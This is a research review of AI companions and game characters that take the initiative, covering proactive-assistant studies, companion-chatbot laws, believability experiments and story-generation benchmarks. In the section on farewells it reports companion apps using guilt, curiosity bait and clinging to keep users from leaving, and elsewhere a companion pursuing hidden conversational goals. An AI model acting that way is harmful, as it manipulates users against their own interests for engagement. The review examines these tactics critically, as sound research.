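Experiments with assistants have had mixed results on whether people mind when software makes the first move. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) studied people scrolling through posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. They made each feed repetitive by filling it mostly with two categories, such as food and fashion. For 14 people, a button appeared after about 20 posts. When they tapped it, an assistant remarked on the pattern in their feed and offered new directions they could click. Another 14 had a chat panel that asked how it could help and waited for them to type.

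People whose assistant spoke first rated how in control they felt at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those whose assistant waited, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also looked at more kinds of content (7.4 categories against 4.1). Half of the group whose assistant waited hadn't opened the chat panel after five minutes, some because they didn't know what to say. When asked afterwards, 11 of the 14 people in this group said they would have preferred the assistant to speak first.

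This evidence against leaving everything to the user is weaker than it looks. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a modest loss of control. Only the assistant that spoke first offered choices to click, so the choices may explain much of its success. It also said nothing until the user tapped the button, so users still decided whether it spoke.

Participants in an earlier part of the same research did want limits. Nine of 12 preferred an assistant that commented after several minutes of browsing over one that waited for a request or one that commented after every refresh. One said that comments after every refresh would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder".

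Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found more resistance. They asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client and getting help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. In some versions the worker asked for the help, and in others it came unrequested. The participants then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of being good at their job.

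| Who helped | Threat when the worker asked | Threat when nobody asked |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help felt more threatening from either source, although the difference for ChatGPT was small. In a second experiment, with 571 workers and an AI tool inside PowerPoint, the threat score was 2.47 when the worker had asked for help. It was 2.93 when the tool offered help and waited for permission, and 2.84 when it had already drafted the presentation, so waiting for permission didn't make the help less threatening. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept help. But all of them were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary situation, and they might get used to a real tool after a week.

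These results apply only partly to characters. Harari and Amir attribute the threat to the implication that the person can't do the job alone. That explanation wouldn't apply to a companion that writes "good morning", but it would apply to a game character who tells a player how to solve a puzzle she was enjoying, or to a companion that starts giving her career advice.

Xie and Qi's participants had trouble starting from an empty chat box, and that finding probably applies better to companion apps. Someone who opens one after a dull day may not know what to say either, and it would help if the character began. But the participants were already looking at the screen, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel if the assistant messaged them at dinner.

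*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a companion's situation because it covers repeated contact in daily life. For two weeks, an AI coach started a conversation with each of 12 graduate students every morning to plan the day and every evening to review it. Over 336 conversations, the students accepted some suggestions, bargained over others and corrected the coach's assumptions, but at times they also resisted or stopped engaging. The coach could be rigid, interrupted them and promised more than it could do. The students had all agreed to these check-ins when they joined the study, so even agreed contact can go badly, and users need an easy way to put it off.

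None of these three studies compared a companion that writes first with one that waits. They do suggest that people often welcome an opening line once they have started a session, and that an offer can do harm even when it is phrased as a question.

### When the user tries to leave

Initiative also matters at the end of a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companions do when a user says goodbye. People often say goodbye instead of just closing the app. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye therefore lets the software detect that the user is about to leave.

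The researchers tested six of the most downloaded companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. Of the replies to 1,200 such farewells, 43% used one of six manipulative tactics. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty, with lines such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Others tried to make the user curious by mentioning a selfie they had just taken, or described holding on to the user to stop them from leaving.

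The tactics worked, at least in the short run. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye, such as the number of messages they sent, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. But in the final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would give up the app and speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

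The participants were recruited for a controlled chat, and people attached to a companion may react differently. De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Users who think of a companion as a partner may find its plea not to leave painful, even if the same plea might seem absurd from a stranger.

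These results show why a program shouldn't treat a long conversation as proof that its user is happy. Horvitz's rule counts only the value to the user, but most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when the user stays for any reason. If a developer trains a companion to maximise time in the app, it may learn to make people feel guilty even if nobody told it to.

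They also reveal a gap in the simplest version of the view. A manipulative reply to "goodbye" is reactive, since it answers something the user has just said, so a companion that never writes first could still send one every evening. Leaving the initiative with the user therefore has to include letting her end a conversation, as N.E.K.O's code does by pausing contact after a farewell.

### The law at the end of 2026

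Lawmakers have started to regulate AI companions, but few of their rules deal with who initiates contact. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It took effect at the start of 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The company that runs a companion must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

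The law exempts video game characters only if their replies are limited to the game. A character that can discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game, is not exempt. An innkeeper who talks about flour and her missing brother is probably exempt, but may not be if she will also listen to a player describe his divorce.

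The California law has no rule about unprompted messages from companions, though for users known to be minors it requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use. Legislators knew about unprompted messages, since one analysis for the California Legislature describes chatbots that write "I miss you" to inactive users to make them feel guilty. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more, according to an Assembly analysis. The Assembly's amendments significantly narrowed the bill, according to a later analysis for the Legislature, and the final law doesn't contain this requirement.

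Washington State's *ESHB 2225* addresses the matter more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship or prolong one. These techniques include "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". According to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, they also include feigning distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation. Applied to the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, this rule would have covered many of the replies they recorded, provided the user was a minor.

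This law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, as National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) reports, and the ban doesn't protect adults. It is also unclear how the ban applies to stories. A message that the innkeeper misses a 15-year-old player clearly invites the player back for companionship. A message that she has news of her brother invites the player back for the plot, but if the player is fond of her, a court may have to decide whether that difference matters.

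Oregon restricts manipulative engagement more than California does, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states had enacted laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026. According to MultiState, the companions in these laws differ from ordinary chatbots partly because they can ask unsolicited personal questions. A character that leaves the initiative with the user might therefore fall outside some of the legal definitions, even if people become just as attached to it.

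The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission order companies to hand over information about how they operate. Such an inquiry may lead to a report or to later action against a company, but it doesn't create rules about when a companion may write to users.

### The companion that never writes first

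Many users want characters to take the initiative, which this view would restrict. Nine of the ten people whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had companions that could message them first. The interviewees were enthusiasts who built their own companions, so they don't show what most users want, but nobody tricked them into wanting this feature.

The strongest reason for wanting unprompted messages is that a purely reactive companion can feel flat. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is dreading a job interview on Thursday. A friend who remembered would ask on Thursday evening how it went. A companion that waits for her to raise the subject may remember the interview, but she has no reason to think the interview matters to the character. The Oz group made much the same point about fictional characters when it required them to have their own drives.

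Relying on people to ask also has a drawback. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that purely reactive systems fail people who can't yet say what they need. They discuss systems that help people find and understand information, but the argument also applies to someone who is too low to open an app and say so.

Kaur and colleagues also want limits on initiative, and they borrow a model from workplace research. In this model, employees must carry out some duties as prescribed. Beyond those duties, they can use their initiative where mistakes are easy to correct, but they overreach if they go further. A companion can try an odd question during a conversation, since the user can laugh it off or change the subject. It has less room for error with a notification, which can wake the user, because an apology won't restore lost sleep.

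This suggests a compromise that keeps most of the user's control. The companion can prepare its question about the interview on Thursday but hold it until she next opens the app. She still decides when they talk, and the character can still raise a topic of its own. The drawback is that she may not see the question until Saturday, and if she is the kind of user who most needed somebody to ask, she may never see it.

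For such users, defenders of this view can accept unprompted messages that the user has agreed to receive. Zargham and colleagues report that people typically prefer little initiative from a system at first and accept more as they get to know it. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative a tool may take and easily postpone its suggestions. A companion could therefore start with notifications off and let the user turn them on when she wants them. If the companion increased its initiative automatically, the company would again be guessing how much she wants, and it would have a financial interest in overestimating.

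A user can agree to receive messages from a companion without approving each one. She could allow two a week, none after nine in the evening, and have code stop them all as soon as she says no, until she turns them on again. Part of the pleasure of a message is that nobody asked for it, and the companion would still choose the evening and what to write about. A question about her interview could still surprise her, and she would always know how to stop the messages.

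## Does initiative make a character more believable?

Most arguments for initiative assume, as the Oz group did, that a character with drives of its own seems more alive. People who want their AI companions to message them first often assume this too. Few researchers have tested the idea directly, and the closest studies used similar names for different measures.

Initiative can affect three separate outcomes. An innkeeper who sets off for the mill unprompted may *seem alive*, which is believability in the Oz group's sense. She *stays in character* if leaving her guests fits what the player knows about her. She may be less *pleasant to deal with*, especially for a player who arrives to find the inn shut. A single unprompted act can therefore improve the first outcome and damage the other two. Research does not always cover all three. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a study that maps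 the field, looks for believability, consistency and agency, but its list of outcomes omits whether players enjoyed dealing with the characters.

### What the Smallville interviews measured

Park and colleagues tested the residents of Smallville by interviewing them after two game days. They wrote 25 questions that required the characters to describe themselves, remember people and events, state their plans, react to emergencies such as a burning breakfast, and draw conclusions about people they knew.

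The software answered each question in four versions. The first used the full architecture, the second had no access to the character's reflections, the third had no access to reflections or plans, and the fourth had none of the character's memories. For a fifth version, a worker hired online watched a replay of the character's life, read its memories and wrote answers in its voice. Then 100 adults in the United States each watched a replay of one character and ranked the five versions of its answers to five questions from most to least believable.

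The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players. Two versions with the same rating should each win about half of the comparisons between them.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Written by a hired worker | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

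Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two versions. At TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the top two versions means that the better one wins about 69% of comparisons. The 1.2-point gap associated with plans means about 58%. Park and colleagues put the distance between the top and bottom versions at eight standard deviations. A standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating, so this figure mostly shows how certain the ranking is rather than how much better the top version is.

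Reflections helped Maria, for example, to suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang. Without them, she said she didn't know what he liked.

The result for plans is harder to interpret. One interview question asked what the character would be doing at ten the next morning, and a character that cannot look up its plans has to make up an answer. All the versions also drew on the same two days, during which the characters had run on the full architecture. Removing the plans therefore took away information during the interview but did not change what the character had done. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged, making them hard to compare. They expected it to understate the differences between versions.

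The test did not isolate initiative, since the characters only answered questions. The evaluators had seen characters act unprompted in the replay, but the replay was the same for all five versions. A character that had spent two days thinking about her neighbours, without doing anything on her own initiative, might have done just as well.

The human answers were also a weak comparison. The hired workers were not professional writers, and the researchers had four of the 25 sets of answers redone because they were incoherent or not in the character's voice. Even the winning version made odd mistakes. Tom was unsure whether there was a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he had to discuss the election there. The ratings are for a system from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes with or without reflections.

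### Two cartoon bulls

Bogdanovych, Trescak and Simoff (2016), in *What makes virtual agents believable?*, did try to test self-motivation separately. They had built a simulation, set in 1770, of the Darug, Aboriginal people who lived in part of what is now Sydney. They used a list of believability features by Loyall, a member of the Oz group, to make pairs of short videos in which the characters had a certain feature in one video and lacked it in the other. In the personality pair, for example, women gathering berries had either four distinct temperaments or no distinct personalities.

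In an online survey, 43 people chose the more believable video in each pair. They also rated each video on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely artificial", which the researchers converted into a score from 0 (artificial) to 1 (human).

| Feature | Score with it | Score without it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible limits on strength | 0.73 | 0.15 | Yes |
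| Changing over time | 0.65 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Reacting to events | 0.62 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Appearing to have goals | 0.62 | 0.35 | No |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Self-motivation | 0.27 | 0.35 | Yes, against the feature |

Self-motivation appeared to make characters less believable, but this result came from two Disney cartoons. The researchers used cartoons for this feature alone because they could not find a good way to show it among the Darug. In one, which Loyall had given as an example of self-motivation, a bull blows air through his nostrils and then charges. In the other, a bull charges because he has seen something red.

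The two cartoons differ in much more than self-motivation, while the other pairs showed similar characters in the same setting. It is also odd to ask how human a cartoon bull is, which may explain why both cartoons scored so low.

The significance test is misleading too. 26% of participants found the self-motivated bull more believable and 62% saw no difference, which leaves about 12% for the other bull. The researchers counted "no difference" as not picking the self-motivated bull, then tested whether the share who picked him differed from half. The significant result therefore means that far fewer than half chose him, not that people preferred the other bull. Among the 16 or so participants who had a preference, about two in three chose the self-motivated bull. The paper's table lists the result as negative, but its conclusion is that participants saw no difference.

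Bogdanovych and colleagues warn that they tested each feature with only one scenario, and that some people based their ratings on accidental details such as abnormally sharp turns. The study is best treated as inconclusive on self-motivation. The row on goals is more relevant to AI-played characters. The feature raised the score by 0.27 there, but with so few people this could be chance.

The results are clearer on how characters respond to their world. Removing the limits on a character's strength reduced believability more than removing any other feature. In a second part of the study, 22 people talked to characters by text. Characters that were aware of their surroundings, themselves and the conversation scored 0.76, compared with 0.27 for those that were not. Getting tired and noticing the rain may therefore make an innkeeper more believable than being free to leave the inn would.

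### A prediction about long relationships

Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, cites the 2016 result as evidence against his own view. He suspects that initiative matters much more in a long one-to-one relationship by text than in a scene that people only watch. He argues that a user who gets a message she did not prompt can hardly explain it without supposing that something inside the companion led it to write. Whether she supposes this may depend on how relevant the message is, how intrusive she finds it and how strongly she feels the companion's presence.

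Cochinescu describes the earlier study as one of characters in a virtual world, which is true of its other features but not of the bulls, so the result is an even weaker objection to his view than he acknowledges. But his view is a prediction with no data behind it, and he has an interest in it because he runs Anima Felix, a companion app that sends occasional unprompted messages.

He proposes to test it by randomly assigning people to one of two companions that use the same language model. One only replies, while the other also writes first, with its triggers and a cap on the number of messages set in advance. Both have the same limit on words per turn. Participants would then rate how much their companion seems to have a mind, and Cochinescu predicts a higher rating for the one that writes first. He would also measure how relevant and intrusive people found the messages. He plans to run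 the study once his app has enough users.

A companion that writes first will probably have more conversations, and more conversation could make it seem more alive whoever started it. Cochinescu would report the difference but not routinely correct for it, because the extra conversation is one of the effects of writing first. This is a sound way to test whether unprompted messages work, but it won't show why. A third group could receive the same number of messages, all written in advance by a person and identical for everyone. If their companion seemed just as alive, people would be responding to the contact rather than to any choice they saw behind it, so initiative would be enough without autonomy.

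Cochinescu also proposes telling half the people in each group how the companion's behaviour is produced, to test whether the design is honest. If the advantage of writing first disappeared among them, he would abandon the design, because it worked only when users didn't know how it was done. He accepts that this rule will sometimes discard harmless designs, since explaining how a fiction works can spoil it even when nobody has been deceived.

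### When users know how it works

The ten companion builders Feng and colleagues interviewed knew a lot about how their companions worked. All were women aged 19 to 37, and six had never programmed before. The one whose companion had looked up a school said that knowing a program had triggered the search would not change her feelings. Another, who had built a monitor that reported observations to her companion, said she knew that AI had no consciousness, yet he felt to her like "a being with a soul and consciousness".

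Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the code leaves a choice to the model. If they are right, a timer that sends "good morning" at eight should do little to make a companion seem autonomous, while one that lets the model decide what to do with the next ten minutes could do a lot. The interviews can't confirm this because nobody compared the two.

These women's belief that their companions had a will also changed what they built. One came to think of her companion as her partner and then added a file for his wishes, including those he might never be able to fulfil. Another went to great trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her having to see the letters. He used it only a few times, but she did not regret the work. So the belief that a companion has a life of its own can come before the features that are supposed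 to produce it, which makes it hard to attribute the belief to those features.

Knowing how a companion works had more varied effects in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a month-long study of 22 adults. Their companion, Day, had a goal for each conversation that they did not know about. One woman said of it, "It has a mind of its own." After the month, the researchers showed participants Day's goals, its strategies and the profiles it had made of them. Some felt empowered, but others were disenchanted. Day's users may have reacted differently from the builders because the builders had deliberately left choices open, whereas the users discovered that somebody else had already chosen Day's goals.

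#### Initiative without a timer

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people who have close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community about AI partners, interviews with 13 people, and 43 survey responses, which were left from 502 after the researchers removed spam and doubtful entries.

Participants took many things as signs that a companion could act intentionally, such as picking its own name, suggesting rituals or suddenly calling the user "wife". Disagreement had a similar effect, and several people described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone. Most of these episodes seem to have happened in conversations the user started. A companion can therefore seem to have a will of its own without a timer that prompts it to start conversations. When it disagrees with something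 the user has just said, it isn't taking the initiative at all. This is some reason to give characters opinions before giving them timers.

Only 28 people answered the survey's questions about what their companion was capable of. Moderators of two Reddit communities had asked the researchers to drop these questions, so most of the answers came from a single Discord server. These respondents generally agreed that their companion could reason and make decisions but were more doubtful that it had emotions or awareness, so people can see a will in a companion without thinking that it feels anything.

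In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of these companions, with GPT-5. Survey respondents who had been badly affected by a model change tended to say that their companion now had less autonomy, and some people described companions as "censored" or "lobotomized". They usually blamed the company and thought of the companion as the same person under new restrictions. This could happen without anyone removing a goal or a timer, because the new actor model had different habits and stricter refusals. At least part of the lost autonomy people experienced was therefore the companion no longer staying in character.

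Lee and colleagues recruited their participants from companion communities and TikTok, so their study, like the interviews with builders, left out people who had tried a companion with initiative, felt nothing and deleted it.

### Where the three outcomes part

A character can seem more alive while becoming less pleasant, as Day did. When Day kept returning to a subject and asking how something had made the user feel, people saw more intention in it, and some felt "pushed". When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over the conversation. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study even found companions more authentic when the companions became angry at having their agency questioned.

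A character can take initiative without staying true to its persona. Isabella, for example, kept taking the initiative over her party in Smallville while drifting away from her persona. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) notes that players find characters played by language models engaging and surprising, but quickly notice contradictions. Initiative makes contradictions harder to avoid because the character must not only answer questions in keeping with its persona, but also choose the right thing to do unprompted and the right moment to do it.

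Ordinary faults can still drive a user away from a companion that seems alive. One woman Feng and colleagues interviewed stopped using hers for a while after its personality changed and repairs failed. Another repeatedly corrected hers for choosing the wrong tools, then lost patience and began spending more time with a different model.

People can also believe in a character without seeing much agency in it. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) describes a virtual-reality game in which one group of players met a guilty suspect and the other an innocent one. The players' ratings for overall believability were above 7.5, which the researchers counted as good, while agency scored lowest at 5.34 and personality scored 5.74. The study did not vary how much initiative the characters took, so more initiative might have raised the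 overall rating.

Ratings of believability may also partly reflect whether people like a character. An older study, *How is Believability of Virtual Agent Related to Warmth, Competence, Personification*, found that believability was closely correlated with how warm and competent an agent seemed, and that people can consider an agent believable without treating it as human. If an unprompted message raises a companion's believability score, the reason may be that the character seemed to have a will of its own, or just that the message seemed kind.

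Seeming able to act and seeming able to feel may affect users differently. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) told participants before a chat either that an AI companion had a mind or that it had none. Those told it had a mind were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel a connection with it, but no less sceptical that it could help them grow as a person. People who already thought of the companion as able to act saw more potential for growth, while those who already thought of it as able to feel saw more potential for connection. Since initiative is a sign of being able to act, a designer who adds it to make users feel close to a companion may be encouraging the wrong belief. However, Banks and Li varied only the companion's description, not its behaviour.

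A good test of initiative would measure each outcome separately. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) is a partial model, since its questionnaire has separate items for whether a chatbot seemed humanlike, was pleasant to chat with and joined in at appropriate moments. The paper also distinguishes a chatbot that talks without stopping from one that contributes when it has something relevant to say. A study of characters would also need a question about whether an act suited the character, which people who know the character well should answer.

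The right balance between the outcomes depends on the character's purpose. A villain who interrupts a player's in-game wedding should be unpleasant, and players may remember the scene for years. If a companion character wants to contact its user unprompted on the day of their real wedding, it should either be pleasant or wait until the next day.

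## What happens to a story when nobody directs it?

Believable characters can still end up in a dull story. People who want characters to pursue their own goals expect a plot to grow out of those goals, while people who want a director expect the story to wander without one. Two large experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this. One compared ways of dividing the work between a narrator and the characters, and the other had AI-played characters continue stories that already had human-written endings.

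### Three ways to run the same story

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from StoryBox's) introduced WSE-bench, a test for stories that grow step by step around a player. It has 42 openings, each with one character for the player and four others. A third of the openings take place in Smallville, a third in a game about the Chinese city of Bianjing in the year 1100, and a third in plays such as *Hamlet* and *A Doll's House*. A story runs for up to 20 steps, each ending with three options for the player. A random schedule fixed in advance picks the option, so this player has no aims of its own.

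Suppose the player is a traveller who has just asked the innkeeper for a room. In the first arrangement, a single narrator decides what everyone does next and writes the scene. In the second, one agent proposes actions for the innkeeper, the miller and the other two characters together, then the narrator sees these proposals and writes the scene. In the third, each of the four characters has its own agent, which proposes an action without seeing the other proposals or the player's latest choice, so the innkeeper's agent can't respond to the request for a room. Even then, only what the narrator writes counts as having happened.

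The researchers also tried adding a planning step and a memory step. The planning step arranges the player's attempt and any proposals from the characters into a plan of up to 12 linked events for the narrator. It can merge, delay or drop the characters' proposals. The memory step records lasting changes after each scene, although the model can also read the whole story so far. Using three arrangements, each with or without planning and with or without memory, gave 12 architectures. Running each architecture with 12 models and 42 openings produced 6,048 stories.

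*Coverage*, one of the test's three measures, is the percentage of planned steps that the software produced. Stories that stopped early almost always did so for technical reasons, such as badly formatted output.

*Consistency* depends on when a story first contradicts itself. If the innkeeper's brother drowns at step 3 and pours ale at step 9, the story contradicts itself unless it explains his return. The score estimates the share of stories still free of contradictions at each step and averages it over all 20. Suppose 2 of 42 stories contradict themselves at step 5. The share is then 40/42, or 95%. Ten of the others then break down, leaving 30, and 3 of those contradict themselves at step 12. The share falls to 0.95 × 27/30, or 86%, and the average over the 20 steps is about 92%. Breakdowns don't lower the score, because nobody knows what the missing steps would have contained.

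*Richness* measures how much the story develops:

richness = 100 × √(frequency × breadth)

Frequency measures the number of new developments per step on a logarithmic scale, which reaches its maximum of 1 at 3.5 developments. Breadth is the average of three ratings, which cover the variety of events, change in the characters and their relationships, and growth of the world. Repetition and fine writing do not increase richness. A story with two developments per step has a frequency of log 3 / log 4.5, or 0.73. If its ratings are 3, 4 and 2 out of 5, its breadth is 0.5 and its richness is 60.

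The table shows the average effects for six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Change | Richness | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent proposes for all four characters, compared with the narrator alone | +9.2 | −3.2 | −4.1 |
| Each character has its own agent, compared with the narrator alone | +14.6 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Adding the planning step | +3.4 | −5.3 | −5.5 |
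| Adding the memory step | −2.4 | +0.3 | −14.1 |

Giving characters separate agents therefore makes more happen in the story and adds few contradictions. Most of the gain in richness came from having an agent propose actions at all. Giving each character its own agent instead of a shared one added another 5.5 points, with no clear further loss of consistency. This additional gain may not have come from the characters' independence, because four agents also give the narrator more material than one. A shared agent that had to propose twice as many actions might have done as well.

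The loss of coverage is partly an engineering problem, since every extra agent is another component that can fail. Using separate agents lowered coverage by about 26 points for Kimi K2.6 and by less than 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contradictions are harder to catch in testing, because more than half of the first contradictions that the leading models produced by step 20 came after step 10. A designer who tests a character for only ten steps will miss most of them.

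The other six models all belonged to the Qwen family, and most were small. For them, separate agents raised richness by only 7.0 points and lowered consistency by 12.0. A studio that runs its characters on a small, cheap model may lose more consistency and gain less richness by making the characters independent.

The planning step helped mainly where there was something to coordinate. For the leading models, it raised richness by an average of 5.3 points when each character had its own agent, 4.3 with a shared agent, and a negligible 0.4 with the narrator alone. The effect varied widely between models. Planning raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's richness by 12 points but lowered its consistency by 12, while it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's richness by about 5 points and left its consistency unchanged.

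None of this is evidence for or against directors, because WSE-bench tested nothing like IBSEN's director. The planning step starts afresh each time and arranges what the player and the characters are already trying to do. It has no list of milestones and no ending to steer towards.

### Forty stories without their authors

While WSE-bench compares machine-made stories with each other, *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-made continuations with what a human author wrote. The researchers used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese scripts for short dramas, and checked that none of the models they tested could recall the text. They stopped each story between 50% and 70% of the way through. Software turned everything before that point into a world with characters, and six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each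 played all 40 stories from there.

Nobody steers the plot in these 240 replays. The characters act on their own motivations, while scheduled appointments arrive and background events continue, such as a town running out of groundwater. A model called the worldkeeper, adapted from BookWorld, determines who is in a scene, who acts next and what each action leads to. A referee, also a model, ends the replay when the central tension or every character's goal is settled, or when two rounds in a row bring no material change. Repeating a demand in new words doesn't count as change. Each replay also has a round limit of 40 or fewer.

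| How the replay ended | Number of replays |
|---|---|
| Standstill | 118 |
| Cut off while the story was still moving | 102 |
| Goals failed, changed or settled in another way | 13 |
| A goal achieved | 7 |

By contrast, 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. The author has her accept it, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made the offer. Under all six models, she has neither accepted nor refused when the replay ends.

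Comparing 7 out of 240 with 39 out of 40 exaggerates the gap, because achieving a goal is only one way to settle a tension. A fairer comparison uses a questionnaire on which a judging model rated how close the central tension was to being settled in each version, from 1 to 7. At the end, 39 of the 40 originals scored 6 or 7, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18%). Some of the 102 replays that were cut off might have reached that score with more time. Even if all of them had, almost half of the replays would still have come to a standstill.

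The originals also had the advantage of an author. An author who knows the ending is in effect a director, and can have the offer, the rival and the telegram arrive when the plot needs them. No group of human improvisers continued the same 40 stories from the same point without a plan, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the missing author. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each story has only one human continuation for comparison.

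### Taking the persona away for one decision

The researchers interviewed each character at five points in the replay. The characters' average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, with no general decline, so forgetting who they were does not explain why they stalled. The actor model was still a possible cause.

Zhang and colleagues think of a character's choice as the product of two factors:

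chance of an action ∝ how strongly the persona calls for it × how willing the model is to produce it

Suppose the innkeeper has reached the mill. The numbers here are invented.

| Action | Persona's call | Model's willingness | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the miller to weigh the flour again | 0.1 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Accuse him in front of his customers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Smash his scales | 0.6 | 0.1 | 29% |

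Smashing the scales fits her persona best, but she is more likely to accuse him. If the model's willingness to have her smash them were zero, no persona could make her do it.

An observer sees only the resulting action, so the researchers separated the two factors by rerunning the same decision with the persona replaced by the sentence "You are a character in this story." The character kept its name, location, factual memories and the story so far. Its action in the rerun was the model's default for that situation. A judging model then placed both actions on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes: *yield*, *hold* (wait or avoid acting), *press* (pursue the goal by ordinary means), *oppose*, and *cross* a line by means such as force, threats, theft or deception. The judge also read the persona, without seeing what the character had done, and named the step that fit it.

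One of these decisions comes from a story about two restorers, Caspar and Nell, who have finished a job at Lady Isolde's manor and want to be paid and leave. In round 13 of the replay with GPT-5.5, Isolde orders her servant to keep the front door shut, put Caspar in the foyer and take Nell to the morning room. Caspar's persona values loyalty to a companion in danger, so the judge decided it called for him to oppose the order. With the persona, he did oppose it, telling the servant, "We will proceed together, hands visible, cases shut." Without it, he walked towards the foyer as directed while looking for exits, which the judge labelled as pressing, so the persona had changed what he did.

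The judge's label for the second version is debatable, because the judge's instructions count complying under pressure as yielding, and Caspar was going where he had been told to go. If he was yielding, the persona made an even larger difference. The example also shows that a brave decision may achieve little. Isolde rejected Caspar's refusal, and when the round ended, both restorers were indoors, watched and unpaid, with 23 rounds of the replay left.

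The researchers compared 2,824 such decisions, leaving out characters who had done badly in their interviews. In about three quarters of them, the model's default action already fitted the persona. The persona clearly changed the character's action to one that fitted the persona in 16% to 18% of decisions for five of the models, but in only 7% for Gemini. These figures are probably somewhat low, because the character with no persona still had a history that the persona had influenced. If Caspar has been standing up for Nell for 12 rounds, a model can keep this up without being told that he is loyal.

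The default was too cautious for the persona at one decision in six and too forceful at one in ten. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character crossed it 80% of the time, compared with 66% without the persona. In the other 20% of cases, the character always did something milder.

### How far caution explains the standstills

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the actor model limits how far a character will go. The characters' decisions do lean towards caution, but probably too little to explain why so few stories reached an ending. Characters did what their personas called for more than 80% of the time, and they crossed lines fairly often.

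Part of the explanation may be that pressing, which more than half of the decisions called for, includes asking, proposing, cooperating and negotiating. An innkeeper can ask the miller for his accounts, suggest an independent weighing, and agree to talk again on Thursday. Each step suits her and pursues her goal, but none commits her to anything. The scale measures how hard a character pushes, while an ending usually requires somebody to do something that can't be undone. The secretary could have pressed for better terms all evening without accepting or refusing.

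The instructions to the actor models may have contributed too. The researchers told each model that waiting and de-escalation were acceptable if they suited the character, and added, "Never add drama for its own sake." This is sensible in an experiment about fidelity, because demanding excitement would have hidden the models' own habits. But the same instructions applied when the persona was removed, so the experiment shows how models behave by default when they have permission to be careful. The researchers did not try other wording or replace the worldkeeper, which may itself tend toward situations in which nothing is final.

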